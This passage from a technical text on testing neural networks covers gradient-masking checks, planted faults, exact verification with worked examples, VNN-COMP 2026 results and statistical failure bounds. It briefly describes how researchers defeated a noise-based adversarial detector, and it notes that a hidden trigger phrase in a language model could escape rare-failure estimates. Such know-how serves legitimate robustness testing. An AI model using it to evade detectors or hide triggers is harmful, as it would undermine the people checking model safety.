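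Results that fail these checks sometimes appear in a defence's own evaluation. In its own evaluation, the pixel-coding defence had 80% accuracy against a search that used the network's weights, but only 67% on images generated by attacking a different network. Knowing the weights should have made the search stronger, so the result was a sign that the gradients were misleading. The defence that combined two-way classifiers kept nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by half its range. That is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so a working search should have reduced the accuracy much further.

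The check without a limit suits the small-change rule, because an unlimited search can always reach an image with another label, but it doesn't suit every invariant. In the example network, the score never falls when x1 rises, so even an unlimited search should find no violation of that invariant.

Random testing can fail for a different reason. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random changes per image on a defence for handwritten digits, and the defence's accuracy fell below 50%. It fell because the model used random numbers internally, not because of the changes. The model mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so enough repetition would eventually produce an error.

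To plant a fault, the tester alters a copy of the model so that it has a known violation. In the example network, changing −0.3 to −1.05 leaves seed a in class A, but lowering x1 by 0.1 and raising x2 by 0.1 now moves it to class B. Violations fill about 1% of the allowed square. If the search misses them, finding nothing in the original network is weak evidence that the original has no violations. Gupta and colleagues similarly gave language models ten hidden quirks, and their tool detected nine. A planted fault should be about as hard to find as the faults that worry the tester, but the tester can't easily judge this in advance.

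A search can pass every check and still be weak. One of the 13 defences was a detector that added noise to an image and flagged it if the scores changed in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the evaluation, but the standard attacks had the wrong goal. PGD produces images that the network classifies with unusual confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner method produces images unusually close to the decision boundary, and the detector can recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image with another label, even after noise was added, and the detector caught none of them.

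### Proving that no violation exists

Exact verification avoids relying on the strength of a search. Given enough time, it returns either a violation or a proof that there is none.

One kind of verifier uses constraint solving. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network linear, as in Sun and colleagues' test generator, so a standard solver can find the network's lowest score exactly for that combination. The verifier repeats this for each possible combination of active and inactive neurons.

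Take seed a in the example network, (0.9, 0.3), with changes of up to 0.25. Then x1 lies between 0.65 and 1, and x2 between 0.05 and 0.55. Since x1 is always greater than x2, h1 is always active and h2 never is. Only h3 can switch, which leaves two cases:

- If x1 + x2 is at least 1, s = 3·x1 − x2 − 1.3. Its lowest value is 0.10, at (0.65, 0.55).
- If x1 + x2 is at most 1, s = 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 0.3. Its lowest value is 0.30, at (0.65, 0.35).

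The score is positive in both cases, so the class is always A and the invariant holds. But each additional neuron that can switch may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion.

Branch-and-bound avoids checking most of these cases:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the score over the whole allowed set, using a quick method that may be too pessimistic.
2. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished.
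3. Otherwise, look for a violation. If none turns up, split the allowed set or the two cases of one neuron, and repeat the procedure on each part.

For seed c with changes of up to 0.03, x1 lies between 0.62 and 0.68 and x2 between 0.47 and 0.53. A quick lower bound uses the lowest possible value of each neuron separately. Since h2 is zero throughout these ranges, the bound is 2 times the lowest h1, plus the lowest h3, minus 0.3.

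| Range of x2 | Lowest h1 | Lowest h3 | Bound on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.515 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.515 to 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.015 |

The first bound is negative, although no violation exists. It is too low because it combines the lowest value of h1, which requires a high x2, with the lowest value of h3, which requires a low x2. Splitting the range of x2 in half rules out violations in the lower half, and splitting the upper half again rules them out in the rest.

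A better bound makes the splits unnecessary. If the verifier keeps the formulas h1 = x1 − x2 and h3 = x1 + x2 − 1 instead of just their lowest values, it can combine them into s = 3·x1 − x2 − 1.3, whose lowest value here is 0.03. The same formula holds throughout the square around seed c for any ε below 0.0375, and its lowest value there, 0.15 − 4ε, is positive. This proves the invariant at seed c for all those sizes.

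In larger networks, many neurons can switch. A verifier can enclose each of these between two straight lines, calculate bounds from the lines, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on networks with from 100 to 138 million parameters. The properties included the small-change rule for images, monotonicity, limits on prediction error, and the stability of controllers for moving machines. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations.

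Verification is less scalable than results on the largest network, VGG-16, suggest. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which is far easier to verify than letting all 150,528 pixel values change. For two CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The organisers had removed the easiest images, so the share would be higher on an ordinary sample. Small networks are much easier to verify. On networks with about 13,000 parameters, three tools solved all 186 problems about aircraft collision warnings within about two minutes each, although some of these problems originally took days.

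The competition results also show that a search can miss violations. The designers of one set of 69 problems, about networks that help run a power grid, adjusted the problems until a simple PGD search found no violation. α,β-CROWN then proved that the property held in 62 cases and found a violation in 6, leaving one unsolved. If the competition used the same cases that the designers had checked, the property held in about nine in ten of the cases where the search had found nothing. That share depends on the problems, so a tester can't assume it elsewhere.

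Verification can also give a range when it can't settle every case. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% of 10,000 images kept their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. It ran out of time on another 6.58%, so the true share lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A search alone can give only the upper end of such a range, because finding a violation rules an image out, but finding none doesn't prove that the image keeps its label.

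For text, the proofs are narrower. One set of problems concerned small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks whether a chatbot is human. Each network's input was a list of 30 numbers that another model computed from the sentence. The designers generated paraphrases, treated each one's 30 numbers as a point, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. They asked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly. A proof covers the generated paraphrases, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

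Rules about pairs of runs are becoming easier to state because the competition's new format for writing properties lets a property refer to more than one network. A tester needs this to compare a model with its compressed copy.

Even a proof can be wrong if the software that produced it has a bug. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the competition's fourth-place tool and one from the winner. The competition checks for such errors with problems whose answers are known and with violations that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. A tool that reports a proof where there is a hidden violation has a bug.

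Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. At seed c with ε set to exactly 0.0375, the lowest score is 0, but a computer might round it to a tiny positive number and report class A instead of B. The 2026 competition ran each claimed violation through one fixed version of the software, which makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle which answer is mathematically right. If the input was allowed and the output missed the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the claim could not count against another tool's proof.

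### What random tests can show

When a network is too large to verify, a tester can still put a limit on how often it fails in use. Suppose it fails on a share p of real inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tester runs 10,000 inputs and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A rate of 0.03% would still mean about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million inputs without a failure.

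The inputs must be independent and come from real use. Li and colleagues, who studied how to estimate accuracy with fewer labels, give the example of a hospital that buys a model for reading scans. The model may have performed well on the provider's patients, but the hospital needs results for its own patients and equipment. Checking each scan may require a biopsy, so 10,000 tests could be impractical. Related inputs also provide less evidence, so 10,000 video frames from ten car journeys may be worth little more than ten independent tests.

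The limit also depends on what share of failures the oracle catches. If it catches only half, 10,000 passes limit the rate of failures it would catch to 0.03%, and therefore the rate of all failures to 0.06%.

None of this applies to tests that a search chooses one after another. In the network with rounded inputs, a gradient search could take 10,000 steps without leaving seed c. By the formula, the failure rate would be below 0.03%, but the search has tested only one point. A strong search, in contrast, overstates the failure rate. It could find violations at half of all seeds even if the model fails on fewer than half of its real inputs.

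A tester can validly combine search with random sampling by drawing 10,000 seeds at random from real use, fixing the search settings in advance, and running the same search around each seed. If no run finds a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this search would succeed at fewer than 0.03% of such seeds. This bound holds even though the search adapts within each run, because the seeds are still independent. It applies only to this search, and a stronger one could succeed more often.

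### Estimating failures too rare to see

Importance sampling gets more information from each test by sampling dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for this. If situation x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in testing, a failure in x gets weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a car meets ice on one drive in 1,000, and its control system fails on 1% of icy drives and no dry ones. The true failure rate is one in 100,000 drives, so 10,000 ordinary test drives would probably show no failures. If half of the test drives are icy instead, the tester should see about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the share of real drives that are icy divided by the share of test drives that are, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/10,000, or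 one in 100,000. Chance would typically shift this estimate by about 14%.

The estimate can be badly wrong if failures also occur outside the conditions the tester focuses on. Suppose the system also fails on one dry drive in 10,000. The true rate is then about 11 in 100,000, but there is about a 61% chance that the 5,000 dry tests show no failure and the tester still estimates about one in 100,000. Uesato and colleagues chose episodes with a failure predictor and corrected the estimate in a similar way, so a predictor that overlooks one kind of failure could cause the same problem.

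For language models, a tester can instead extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so a tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular forbidden reply is without waiting for it to appear.

Suppose the tester tries 10,000 prompts. The forbidden reply has a probability above one in a million on 100 of them, above one in 100,000 on ten, and above one in 10,000 on one. Each time the threshold rises tenfold, the number of prompts above it falls to a tenth. If that pattern continues, then among 10 million similar prompts we should expect about one on which the model gives the forbidden reply at least 10% of the time, even though none of the original 10,000 came close to that rate.

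The weak point is the assumption that the pattern continues. A secret phrase that reliably triggers the reply would break the pattern, and the 10,000 prompts might contain no sign that such a phrase exists. The calculation also covers only the particular reply that the tester specified, not other harmful wordings of it. A tester can check the method by extrapolating from 1,000 of the prompts and comparing the forecast with the other 9,000. This measures the error over a ninefold range, which is weak evidence about the error over a thousandfold range.

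### What a test report should state

A reader can't tell which of the three explanations applies from the words "no violations found". A useful report should give:

1. The invariant, including the exact relation and the oracle that checks it.
2. The allowed set, and how the tester chose the seeds.
3. The methods, with their settings and the access to the model that each one had.
4. The budget, such as the number of seeds, steps, restarts and queries.
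5. The results of the diagnostic checks, including any that failed.
6. The remaining uncertainty, separating what the tester has proved from what the search merely failed to disprove.

If attackers are a concern, the report should also include what they are assumed to know. Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming at least that attackers know the model's design and training method and can send it inputs. They also advise against assuming attackers have little computing power. A defence that slows the same search from one second to ten doesn't make the model more robust.

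A tester who uses several searches should combine the results for each seed when reporting them. Suppose one search finds violations at the first 50 of 100 seeds and another at the last 50. Reporting them separately suggests that the model resists half of all attacks, but an attacker who tries both searches will succeed at every seed.

Releasing the model and the code lets others check the claims. The code for all 13 defences in the 2020 study was public or available on request, which made it possible to find out that the defences didn't work.

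The report for the example network could be very short: "The invariant is that moving each input by at most 0.03 doesn't change the class. Exact verification proves it at seeds a, b and c, assuming exact arithmetic. The tester has not checked any other seeds."
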